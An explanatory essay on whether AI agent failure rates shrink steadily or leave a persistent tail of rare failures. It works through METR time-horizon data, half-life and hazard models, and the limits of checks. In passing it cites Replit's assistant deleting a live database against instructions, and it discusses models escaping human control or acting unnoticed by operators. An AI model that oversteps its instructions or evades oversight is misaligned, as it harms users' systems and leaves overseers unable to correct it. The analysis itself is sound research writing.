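# Leading indicators of whether AI agent reliability gaps close smoothly or leave a persistent tail of failures

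## What a reliability tail is and what an indicator can tell

An AI agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions with tools to finish a task. It might run code, search the web, edit files or issue a refund in a company's database, often before anyone has checked the result. Agents have improved fast. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had about an even chance of finishing software tasks that take a human engineer twelve hours. But an even chance is far from dependable, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review by a large international group of experts, describes even leading agents as unreliable enough to pose risks and hamper deployment in many settings.

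Researchers disagree about how those failures will change. Some expect them to become rarer by a similar proportion with each generation of models, until agents need no supervision for most work. Others expect the common failures to disappear but rare, varied ones to remain, so someone will have to keep supervising the agents.

### Nines, and what an average hides

An agent's success rate is the share of tasks it completes correctly. Engineers count high success rates in nines, so 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three, and each extra nine cuts the failure rate tenfold. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy popularised the phrase "march of nines" for the work of turning a good demonstration into a dependable product. VentureBeat quotes him as saying that "every single nine is the same amount of work."

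Each extra nine of per-step reliability matters because errors compound. If a task has *n* steps and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *p* to the power *n*. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) calculates that over 100 steps, 99% reliability per step gives a 36.6% chance of completing the task, and 95% gives 0.6%. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%. The formula understates success on real work, since agents can notice and repair some of their own mistakes, and many mistakes do no damage. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) mapped failures in long runs of coding, computer use and scientific work, and found that the errors agents make most often are not the ones that cause a run to fail.

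How reliable an agent must be depends on the job. A programmer who reads every suggestion can tolerate one wrong suggestion in ten. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what agents can do on their own, notes that where errors are costly and checking is hard, some tasks need success rates of 98% or more before automating them is worthwhile. *New Paper*, a post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, sets the bar for unsupervised, high-stakes work at three to five nines (99.9% to 99.999%). Aviation aims for one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. An agent's reliability gap is the difference between its success rate and the rate it needs to work unsupervised.

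Stating the reliability gap as one percentage leaves out how predictable and how costly the failures are. Suppose two agents each handle 1,000 refund requests and get 95% right. The first fails on exactly the 50 requests that involve two currencies. Once the company knows this, it can send those 50 to a clerk and let the agent handle the other 950 alone. The second also fails 50 times, but nothing about a request predicts failure, so a person has to check all 1,000 to catch the mistakes. Now suppose 49 of the second agent's mistakes cost $10 each to fix, and the last sends $50,000 to the wrong account. Its mistakes cost $50,490 in total, while the first agent's would cost $500 at $10 each, even if the company rerouted nothing.

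Real agents show both patterns. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a GPT-5 agent always solved about a third of tasks of around two hours, never solved another third, and solved the rest only some of the time.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with measures borrowed from safety engineering. It scores agents on whether they behave consistently across repeated runs, cope with altered conditions, predict when they are likely to fail, and limit the damage when they do. It leaves the last measure, safety, out of the overall score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would look fine in an average. Instead, it reports safety separately and sets a hard constraint that safety must not decline. Its examples of what an average can miss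 include Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

### Two shapes of the failure curve

*Smooth closure* means that an agent's failure rates keep falling at a roughly constant proportional pace, for rare and costly failures as well as common ones. A *persistent tail* is a remainder of rare, varied failures that shrinks much more slowly than the average failure rate. The two are hard to tell apart on an ordinary chart of failure rate over the years, where almost any improvement looks like a curve sinking towards zero. On a logarithmic scale, where each step down the axis is a tenfold cut, smooth closure appears as a straight falling line. With a persistent tail, the line starts out just as steep and then flattens, as the common failures disappear and the slow remainder makes up more and more of what is left.

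A made-up example shows how late smooth closure and a persistent tail diverge. Both cases start at a 10% failure rate. Under smooth closure, the whole rate halves every six months. Under a persistent tail, nine of the ten percentage points halve every six months, but the last point, which consists of odd and varied failures, halves only every three years.

| Years from start | Failure rate, smooth closure | Failure rate, persistent tail |
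|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 0.63% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0.16% | 0.64% |
| 4 | 0.04% | 0.43% |

The two failure rates differ elevenfold after four years, but after one year they are 2.5% and 3.0%, and telling those apart with any confidence would take several thousand graded tasks. METR's suite, which is among the most closely watched, has a couple of hundred. Watching the average failure rate therefore gives an answer only after most of the decisions that depended on it have been made.

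If every nine takes the same effort, as Karpathy says, and developers put in the same effort each year, the failure rate falls tenfold at regular intervals, which is a straight line on the logarithmic chart. Rabanser and colleagues likewise expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on track for three to five nines. Equal difficulty alone supports a shallow line. For a persistent tail, either the next nine has to be harder than the last, or the rare failures have to be a kind that the usual improvements don't fix.

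### What depends on the answer

Whether reliability gaps close smoothly or leave a persistent tail most directly affects when agents can work without supervision, and the effect varies greatly across jobs. In the invented example, agents can do a job that needs 98% success after about fourteen months under smooth closure and seventeen under a persistent tail. For a job that needs 99.9%, the wait is about three years and four months under smooth closure and ten years under a persistent tail. The difference could therefore matter little to firms planning for ordinary office work, but it would matter to a hospital or a bank's payments department.

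It also matters for safety, where unreliability has so far provided some protection. Musheno, in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, argues that a skill becomes significantly dangerous when it lets more people reach a harmful outcome, or substantially raises the speed, scale, reliability or concealment with which they can reach it. A model that can do each part of a long harmful task but fails somewhere along the way is less of a threat than one that completes it. Evaluators have relied on this. In November 2025 METR judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk improvement in terms of automating AI research or copying itself beyond human control, partly because its success rate fell to one half on tasks that take a person about two hours and 42 minutes.

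That margin has since narrowed. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed their early warning threshold. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published in August, describes growing evidence of the abilities a model would need to undermine human control, but judges them still insufficient for a loss of control.

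How much protection a tail of failures would give depends on the harm. Someone who can easily attempt a break-in a thousand times needs only one success, not high reliability. Unreliability protects more where a single mistake ends or exposes the plan, as it would for a model trying to act for weeks without its operators noticing. That protection ends predictably if the reliability gap closes smoothly and lasts longer if it doesn't, though the same failures then also affect all the legitimate work people give to agents.

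### When a reading counts as evidence

The average failure rate distinguishes the two views only late, so we need quantities that distinguish them sooner. A *leading indicator* here is a quantity that we can observe now and that takes different values depending on which view is right. The second condition matters more, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose someone thinks smooth closure and a persistent tail are equally likely. A new figure then comes out that had a probability of 0.6 if the gap is closing smoothly and 0.2 if a tail persists. Multiplying each view's starting probability by the probability of the figure under that view gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for closure and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for the tail. The updated probability of closure is 0.30 / 0.40, or 75%.

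How far the odds move depends only on the three-to-one ratio, so a rarer figure, with probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02, would have moved them just as far. Someone who started at 20% for closure would end at 43%, so two people can read the same number correctly and still disagree. A second reading of the same strength would take the first person from 75% to 90%, provided it was independent evidence and not, say, another test built from the same tasks.

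If the figure was equally likely under both views, it leaves the odds between them unchanged. This holds whether its probability was 0.6 or 0.01, even though a result as unlikely as the second would make headlines. Much of the evidence people cite in this argument is of this kind. Both views predict that average benchmark scores will rise and that somewhere an agent will delete something it shouldn't. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on how agents fail, likewise argues that rising scores do not establish that the failures behind them have gone, nor do the failures establish that progress has stopped.

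Curves of success against task length cannot show whether an agent's hazard rate falls as a task goes on, although several analysts had concluded from them that it does (Zhao, 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*). The hazard rate is the chance that the agent makes a fatal mistake in the next stretch of work, given that it has made none so far. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 50% risk of a fatal mistake every hour, the other half carry a 5% risk, and neither risk ever changes. The average hazard is 27.5% in the first hour but about 8% in the fifth, because by then the agent has already failed most of the hard tasks and nearly all the surviving runs are on easy ones. The hazard seems to fall although it is constant within every task. Zhao proves that the usual curves also fit a hazard that rises within each task, and that repeated runs of the same tasks can tell the cases apart, given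 some assumptions about the runs and the tasks.

Noise also weakens an indicator by pulling the two probabilities closer together. The twelve-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours because the test had few tasks left that were hard enough for the model. An interval that wide is consistent with most predictions anyone would have made. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities that matter for speeding up AI research are getting harder to measure as they grow.

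Indicators also differ in how early they become available. Evaluators can run a laboratory test within weeks of getting access to a model. Error statistics from agents in use take months to become informative, and insurers need a record of claims before they can price the risk. But the earlier figures come from tidier conditions than the work people care about, which the later figures reflect.

Indicators can change for reasons other than reliability. Faulty test tasks can create a false tail. If 2% of a test's tasks are broken, every model levels off at 98% however good it gets, which on a logarithmic chart looks just like a real tail of failures. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service test, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Developers can also raise a score by training towards the measure without fixing the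 failures it is meant to track.

Business figures are open to even more influences. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on VentureBeat's monthly surveys of companies that run autonomous agents. In July, 75% of respondents said that they let agents make certain changes to live systems based on automated checks alone, or were building towards that within a year. In August the figure was 56%. Agents did not get that much worse in a month. A different mix of respondents, a publicised accident or a cautious new policy could each produce such a drop, and the question combines current practice with plans, which are easier to change. A 19-point fall has a fair chance of occurring whether reliability gaps close smoothly or leave a persistent tail, so it should change the odds very little.

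It therefore makes little sense to rely on a single threshold fixed in advance. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns against treating indicators as trip wires that automatically set off a response, partly because AI systems have already passed many thresholds that would have seemed remarkable a few years earlier. It proposes instead tying each observable figure to the underlying question on which forecasters disagree.

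## The case that the gap closes smoothly

METR measures agents by their *time horizon*, the length of task, in human expert time, at which it predicts an agent will succeed at a stated rate. It publishes horizons only for 50% and 80% success, because a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, nearly all very short, and a few broken ones could spoil the result. It still expects horizons "at higher reliability levels to show a similar trend", since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at almost the same speed. If that is right, successors to an agent that succeeds at a job half the time today will reach 99% on it after a calculable wait.

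Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away, if not more. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expected AI to be "as good as the best humans at AI research" within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to match the best experts in every field by 2030. He expects this even though he calls today's AI systems "worse than humans at almost everything" in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Even the best experts make mistakes, so AI could meet his forecast and still miss the three to five nines of reliability that Rabanser and colleagues ask of unsupervised high-stakes work, though matching the best experts would be enough for much other work.

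### A half-life for agents

The simplest model under which METR's expectation holds comes from Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) assumes a constant hazard rate, so the chance that the agent makes a task-ending mistake in the next minute of work is the same however far it has got. This would happen if a task were a long chain of small subtasks and failing any one of them meant failing the whole task. Minutes are measured by how long a human expert would need to do the work, not by how long the agent takes.

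Success then falls exponentially with task length. Each agent has a half-life, *h*, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, or its 50% time horizon. On a task of length *t*, it succeeds with probability 2^(−t/h). Doubling the task length squares the success rate, so an agent with a ten-hour half-life succeeds on 71% of five-hour tasks, 50% of ten-hour tasks and 25% of twenty-hour tasks.

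Setting 2^(−t/h) equal to a success rate *p* and solving for *t* gives the horizon at that rate, t = h × ln(p) / ln(0.5). The 80% horizon is h/3.1 and the 99% horizon is h/69, so the ten-hour agent has an 80% horizon of a little over three hours and a 99% horizon of under nine minutes. The *horizon ratio* is the 50% horizon divided by the horizon at a higher success rate. Under a constant hazard, it is the same for every agent, 3.1 at 80% and 69 at 99%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in Ord's data, METR had measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 3.9. Ord judged that close enough to 3.1, given how noisy the results were.

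The ratios between horizons never change, so doubling the half-life doubles every other horizon, including the nine-minute one that looks so short next to ten hours. That would explain why the 50% horizon in METR's early data doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. The gap also closes smoothly in the strict sense, because once failures on a given kind of task are uncommon, each doubling of the half-life halves their rate.

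Now take one-hour tasks and an agent with a half-life of one hour, which succeeds on half of them. Succeeding on 99% takes a half-life of 69 hours. Since 2 to the power 6.1 is about 69, that means 6.1 doublings, or about 22 months at the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues report. Each further nine multiplies the required half-life by ten, which takes another 3.3 doublings, or a year. At the seven-month pace that METR first reported, and that Ord used, everything takes about twice as long. The same waits apply to tasks of any length, starting from 50% success:

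| Success rate to reach | Half-life required, as a multiple of task length | Doublings | Months at 3.6 per doubling | Months at 7 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.1 | 1.6 | 6 | 11 |
| 90% | 6.6 | 2.7 | 10 | 19 |
| 99% | 69 | 6.1 | 22 | 43 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 9.4 | 34 | 66 |
| 99.999% | 69,314 | 16.1 | 58 | 113 |

The forecast of five nines in under five years rests on a one-parameter model that assumes a constant hazard, and Ord no longer believes the hazard is constant. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepted, because of Gus Hamilton's reanalysis of METR's data, that the hazard falls during a task. This means that agents do worse on short tasks than the half-life formula predicts. The forecast of steady closure can still hold if the shape of the curve stays the same from model to model while the overall hazard shrinks, and Hamilton's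 estimates show the shape hardly changing as models improved. On the curve he fitted, each doubling of the horizons cuts failures on short tasks by about a third instead of a half, so reaching 99% takes longer, but the trend on the logarithmic chart is still a straight line.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that between about two and thirty minutes, human completion time barely predicts how hard a task is for an AI. The ten-hour agent's 99% horizon, just under nine minutes, is in that range. The half-life formula gives this agent a 97% success rate on thirty-minute tasks, so if two-minute tasks are nearly as hard for it, it probably isn't at 99% on those either. But an agent that does reach 99% on two-minute tasks should need little further improvement to reach 99% on thirty-minute ones.

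All these waits also assume that the doublings keep coming. METR has seen no sign of growth slowing, but it warns that fitting an S-shaped curve to data from only its early, steep part can put the ceiling almost anywhere, so the steady growth so far is weak evidence about when a slowdown might start. Still, cautious forecasts have done badly. In January 2026 Cotra forecast that the 50% horizon would rise from about five hours to about 24 by the end of the year. Within weeks a new model had reached roughly twelve hours, and she wrote that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that the pace would fall back towards seven months per doubling in 2026 or 2027, as AI companies ran out of room to scale up reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts). That may yet happen in 2027. But METR's November update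 found some abilities still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The sharpest dispute is over whether the benchmark trend applies to real work. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon on actual research inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart implied. One reply Naam lists is that some of those tasks may have been impossible, which would hold down the 80% horizon just as broken test tasks create a false tail.

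### Checking and trying again

A company can cut its failure rate by checking the agent's work and sending back whatever is wrong, without waiting for better models.

Suppose an agent gets 10% of its tasks wrong, and a separate check misses 10% of those errors. If the check's misses are unrelated to what caused the errors, wrong answers get through on 1% of all tasks. The agent retries the 9% that the check caught, under the same check, and after enough rounds the total error rate settles at about 1.1%. A second, equally good and independent check lowers it to about 0.1%. Each check cuts the error rate about tenfold and takes one more run, while under the half-life model the same improvement takes a year of progress.

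The gain is larger in long tasks. In the earlier example, an agent that is 99% reliable at each step completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. If a check after every step catches nine in ten mistakes and the agent fixes them, each step becomes 99.9% reliable and the agent completes the task 90% of the time.

Agents seem to have room to improve at recovering from their own mistakes. Ord took their roughly constant hazard as a sign that they do this badly. The people METR tested succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, their success rate on twelve-hour tasks would have been about 6%, but it was above 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at repairing earlier mistakes, though he notes that pooling testers of different ability would produce the same pattern.

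The arithmetic holds only if the check and the agent make mistakes independently, and often they won't. A checker that learned from much the same data as the agent will tend to miss the same things. If it can never detect one in twenty of the agent's mistakes, no number of checkers like it will bring a 10% failure rate below 0.5%. The obvious remedy is to use different kinds of checks, such as a test suite that runs the code, a rule that compares each refund with the original payment, or a clerk who looks at a sample. This is easiest where a computer can determine whether the work is right. Mathematics is the clearest case, and recent progress there did most to change Patel's mind.

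Retrying also assumes that the failed attempt did no lasting harm. A check that ran after Replit's assistant had deleted the live database would have come too late. According to a comment under *METR Time Horizons*, software does fairly well on this count because results are easy to verify and backups make most mistakes reversible, while military operations are "pretty rough". Extra runs can therefore improve reliability in programming, but mostly not in surgery.

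### Faster research

AI now does much of the work of improving AI, so the remaining failures should get more attention, and sooner. The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Drawing on eleven weeks of interviews and internal data, the evaluators estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI.

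Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers must be working if the overall pace of AI progress has doubled. Progress is the product of training compute and better methods, so if compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast. Better methods depend on both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra settles on roughly tenfold, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold.

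Ten times the labour would let a company chase failures that nobody had time for in 2025. If the pace of improvement doubled again, the 22-month wait for 99% would shrink to eleven. (The 3.6-month doubling time probably reflects some of the existing speed-up already, so halving the wait now would count it twice.)

It is uncertain how much weight this can bear, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica notes that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Forecasters who follow this closely still disagree. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than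 50%.

The argument also has a logical flaw, because faster research speeds up both curves. Suppose again that a persistent tail takes ten years to reach 99.9% and smooth closure takes forty months. At double speed, they take five years and twenty months, so the tail still takes three times as long. Faster research favours smooth closure only if it fixes rare failures at least as well as common ones.

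Patel thinks advances made for one task spread to others. Researchers designed the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it turned out to be good at predicting text and generating images too. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and people now use them for all sorts of work. GPT-6 can't edit Patel's videos, but it does nearly everything far better than GPT-3 did. This is good evidence that average performance rises across tasks, but weaker evidence about rare failures.

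The same problem affects what researchers choose to measure. Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, objected that the hard part is turning fuzzy goals into measures that a system can't game. Patel replies that AI research already has good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game and how many open mathematical problems it solves. Those track general ability, but an agent that mishandles one routine refund in a thousand could easily score the same on all of them as an agent that mishandles one in ten thousand.

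People still have to build the tests that find such failures, and AI isn't yet much help. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Agents' help with research inside OpenAI is uneven. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models), according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher, and a true automated researcher should be able to write those tests.

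## The case that a tail of failures persists

Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Stephan Rabanser, of Princeton University, doubt that faster AI progress alone will make agents reliable. They separate accuracy, which is how often an agent succeeds, from reliability, which concerns how it fails. Across 15 models and two years of releases, they found that accuracy rose while reliability improved only a little. They expect this lag to hold back deployment until developers treat reliability as a goal of its own, and suggest that it also helps explain why AI has changed the job market so gradually. The gradual change is weak evidence of a reliability lag, because companies are slow to redesign work around any new technology, as Nathan Witkin notes in *AI's Reliability Gap*.

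Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent with perfect accuracy would also be perfectly consistent, so enough capability would bring reliability with it. But they say agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks and will probably stay far from it, since researchers keep moving on to harder benchmarks. When a company similarly gives a better agent harder work, the failure rate it sees could stay level for years even as the agent improves at every task.

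The Princeton researchers also explain how they could be wrong. Their reliability scores would reach 100% in three years if they kept rising in a straight line. The researchers reject that forecast because they expect each additional nine of reliability to be equally hard to achieve. According to Princeton's *Key Findings*, recent models state their confidence more accurately and break fewer rules, which the researchers take as a sign that deliberate optimisation works. Consistency may have lagged only because developers haven't tried hard to improve it, but outsiders can't confirm that without knowing how companies train their models.

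These researchers see it as an open question whether general methods such as reinforcement learning will improve agents across the board or each aspect of reliability will need painstaking work. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, expects AI to change the economy gradually, unless something like recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) breaks the pattern.

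### The price of the next nine

Karpathy's pessimism comes from self-driving cars. He led Tesla's work on them from 2017 to 2022, and in October 2025 he told Patel why they had taken so long. A truck was driving itself on roads in 1986, and after a perfect ride around Palo Alto in a Waymo car in 2014, he thought the product was very close. He estimates that his team got through two or three nines of reliability in about five years at Tesla. He says each nine took the same amount of work, because real-world use keeps revealing new "pockets of behavior that need patching."

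He expects production software to follow the same pattern, since one bad change can leak millions of people's personal data. Patel added that a human driver makes a mistake about once every seven years, but a coding agent with the same error rate per unit of work would make one much sooner, because it produces code constantly.

Whether patching leaves a tail depends on how thinly failures are spread across different kinds. Suppose developers fix one kind of failure at a time, starting with the most common. If each kind is half as common as the one before, four fixes remove 90% of failures, seven remove 99% and ten remove 99.9%. Each extra nine of reliability takes three more fixes, which fits Karpathy's view that every nine takes the same amount of work. If instead the second kind is a quarter as common as the first, the third a ninth, the fourth a sixteenth and so on, the same targets take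 6, 61 and 608 fixes. Each nine then takes about ten times as many fixes as the last, so a team of fixed size will leave a persistent tail.

Language models complicate this, because one training run can fix many kinds of failure at once. Patel argued that much of self-driving's long development went into perception and common sense, which today's models already have, so moving an agent to a new job might be more like taking a working car to a new city. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of those abilities models already have, since they still have plenty of gaps, but he agreed that software spreads far more easily than anything physical.

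Self-driving cars have since done well. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, reports that by June 2026 Waymo's cars had covered over 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than people on the same roads. So the tail of failures can become smaller than the human one. But that took more than a decade, and Waymo started in restricted parts of suburban Phoenix, which had new roads on a grid and reliable sunshine. Karpathy pointed out in 2025 that remote staff still helped the cars, so companies had only "moved them to somewhere where you can't see them." Skorburg thinks the reliability gap for agents will close too, although their developers took the opposite approach and released wide abilities first.

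### Ordinary and unusual tasks

A tail appears whenever agents improve at different speeds on different kinds of work. Suppose 90% of tasks are ordinary. Agents fail 30% of these at the start, and that rate halves every four months. The other 10% are unusual, with odd file formats, conflicting instructions or customers in situations the rules don't cover. Agents fail 60% of these at the start, and that rate halves only every 24 months. The overall failure rate is 0.9 times the first rate plus 0.1 times the second. The last column shows what the failure rate would be if the first year's pace of improvement continued.

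| Years from start | Ordinary tasks failed | Unusual tasks failed | All tasks failed | First-year trend, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 60% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 3.8% | 42% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| 2 | 0.47% | 30% | 3.4% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.06% | 21% | 2.2% | 0.4% |

In the first year, the gap appears to close smoothly, with failures halving about every 5.7 months. Even a test at six months wouldn't reveal the tail, because the true failure rate is then 14.6%, compared with 15.9% under a steady decline. On a suite of 200 tasks, chance alone moves the result by about 2.5 points either way.

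Grading the two kinds of task separately would reveal the tail within the year, since the failure rate on unusual tasks falls only from 60% to 42%. But a 200-task suite that mirrors the real mix contains just 20 unusual tasks. The agent would fail about 12 of them at the start and eight or nine a year later, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

METR's data show signs of such a mixture. For one model, probably Claude Opus 4.5, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* puts the 80% horizon at about 110 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length, but about five minutes for tasks picked at random. The figure for random tasks is lower because very hard tasks lower average success more than easy ones raise it. METR's own estimate was 42 minutes, and someone replying from METR's side could not explain why the figure for random tasks was so low.

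People who expect smooth closure can reply that the 24-month halving time for failures on unusual tasks could shorten. These tasks cause 18% of failures at the start and 56% after a year, so developers have a growing reason to work on them and may target them directly in new models. If failures on unusual tasks halved every six months from the end of the first year, the overall rate would be 1.5% after two years and 0.3% after three, slightly better than the extended trend. But unusual tasks differ from one another, so fixing one kind may do little for the next. The mixture leaves a persistent tail only if improvements on one kind of unusual task carry over poorly to others.

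### Failures early in a task

Under the half-life model, an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work. Hamilton (2026) questioned that assumption by comparing models to whales. A blue whale has a thousand times more cells than a person and lives longer, yet it doesn't get cancer a thousand times as often, probably because its body is better at correcting errors. Hamilton wondered whether larger models might likewise become less prone to fatal mistakes as a task goes on.

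One reanalysis refitted METR's results with a Weibull curve, a standard model of survival times. On this curve, an agent succeeds at a task of length *t* with probability exp(−(t/λ)^κ). The scale λ sets how long the agent tends to last, and the shape κ sets how its hazard rate, the rate of failure given that it hasn't failed yet, changes during the task. A shape of 1 means a constant hazard, as in the half-life model, and a shape below 1 means a falling one. The fitted shape was below 1 for every model, between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models, and 0.37 for people. It had no clear relation to a model's size.

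The 50% horizon divided by the horizon at success rate *p* is (ln 2 / −ln p)^(1/κ). At a shape of 0.7, the ratio is about 5 at 80% success and about 420 at 99%, compared with 3.1 and 69 under a constant hazard. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, the two models give:

| | Constant hazard (shape 1) | Falling hazard (shape 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one-hour tasks | 93% | 87% |
| Success on ten-hour tasks | 50% | 50% |
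| Success on forty-hour tasks | 6% | 16% |
| 80% horizon | 3.2 hours | 2.0 hours |
| 99% horizon | 8.7 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

The total risk over ten hours is the same in both columns. Under a constant hazard, a tenth of that risk falls in the first hour. With a shape of 0.7, a fifth falls in the first hour, and the later hours are safer. This falling hazard helps on a forty-hour task, which includes many of the safer hours, but it makes 99% reliability harder to reach on a one-hour task, which includes only the riskiest hour.

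At the 3.6-month doubling time, an agent that succeeds at a task half the time would need about 31 months to reach 99% on it, instead of 22, and each further nine would take 17 months instead of 12. That progress is slow but steady, so Hamilton's result doesn't by itself imply a persistent tail. But we would also expect a shape below 1 if the tail view were right, because a mixture of ordinary and unusual tasks would make the hazard seem to fall.

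The curve is least trustworthy at high success rates. METR's testers had a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half, so a shape parameter of 0.37 would mean that people reach 99% success only on tasks shorter than a tenth of a second, which is absurd. Hamilton's curve fitted better than METR's for seven models and worse for seven others, yet its 99% horizon is a twentieth as long. Ord, who slightly prefers Hamilton's curve, calls such horizons "deeply uncertain." Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart on very easy tasks would take more than 10,000 such tasks.

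A few failures on easy tasks can also distort the horizon estimates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes refitting Claude Opus 4.6's results as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, and its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The ratio between the two fell from about 11 to about 4, so some of the apparent tail may come from the choice of curve. METR also tried a curve that never rises above 99.5% success, and it predicted held-out results about as well as the ordinary one. The data are therefore about as consistent with a permanent 0.5% failure rate as with none. The best predictions came from giving every model the same slope, which favours smooth closure because it implies that the horizons at every success rate grow at the same rate.

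### When the checker makes the same mistakes

Checking an agent's work may not catch all of these failures, because the agent and its checker may go wrong for the same reason. An agent told to close the old accounts might close those opened longest ago when the manager meant those nobody uses. A checker trained on similar text could interpret the instruction the same way and approve the result.

Suppose an agent gets 10% of its tasks wrong. Half of these errors have causes that a checker always misses, and the checker catches 90% of the rest. Then 5.5% of tasks still end in an undetected error, compared with 1% if the checker caught 90% of all errors independently of their cause. A second checker of the same kind lowers this only to 5.05%.

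Shared mistakes also make the company underestimate its failures. The check flags 4.5% of tasks. If the company believes its checker catches 90% of errors, it will conclude that 5% of tasks went wrong and only 0.5% went wrong undetected, when the true undetected figure is 5.5%. Developers who reward an agent for passing the same check worsen the problem, because training then removes the failures the checker catches and leaves the others.

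Those who expect the gaps to close smoothly can reply that developers could add a different kind of check. A second check that catches nine-tenths of the errors that get past the first, whatever their cause, would cut the 5.5% to 0.55%. Having people review a sample of results also finds large blind spots quickly, but it finds rare ones slowly. If an agent does 10,000 tasks a month and a clerk reviews 100 of the results that passed, about six will be wrong in the first month, and developers can train on them. A blind spot that affects one task in a thousand would appear in the clerk's sample only about once in ten months.

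### Work that nobody can check quickly

In a narrower version of the argument, the tail persists only where people can't check results quickly. Karpathy seems to have moved in this direction. In December 2025, two months after telling Patel that coding agents still felt like schoolchildren, he went from writing 80% of his code himself to having AI write 80% of it, according to Analytics Drift. He says he can't remember when he last corrected it, though this is his impression of his own work, not a measured failure rate. In a 2026 talk summarised in *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering*, he predicted that AI will first automate the work whose results are easiest to verify.

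When work can be checked quickly, developers can reward good attempts in training and agents can retry bad ones. Quick checks also expose rare failures. A nightly run of 1,000 coding tasks will turn up a one-in-a-thousand failure about once a night. A firm that drafts 1,000 contracts a year with the same failure rate would make one such mistake about once a year, and may learn of it only when a dispute reaches court two years later. On this view, agents could soon write software alone, but a person would still have to read every contract.

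METR's finding that models designed no useful new AI evaluations fits this version, since a good evaluation is hard to recognise quickly. The Princeton study fits it less well. Reliability improved moderately on structured customer-service tasks and hardly at all on open-ended ones, but a computer can grade the answers to both. The difference therefore points more to the variety of the tasks, as in the mixture example, than to slow checking.

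Better models might also speed up slow checks. A model could play the other side's lawyer and attack each clause on the day the firm drafts it. This would work as long as the model didn't miss the same problems as the drafter, but it would take a long time to learn from real disputes whether it did.

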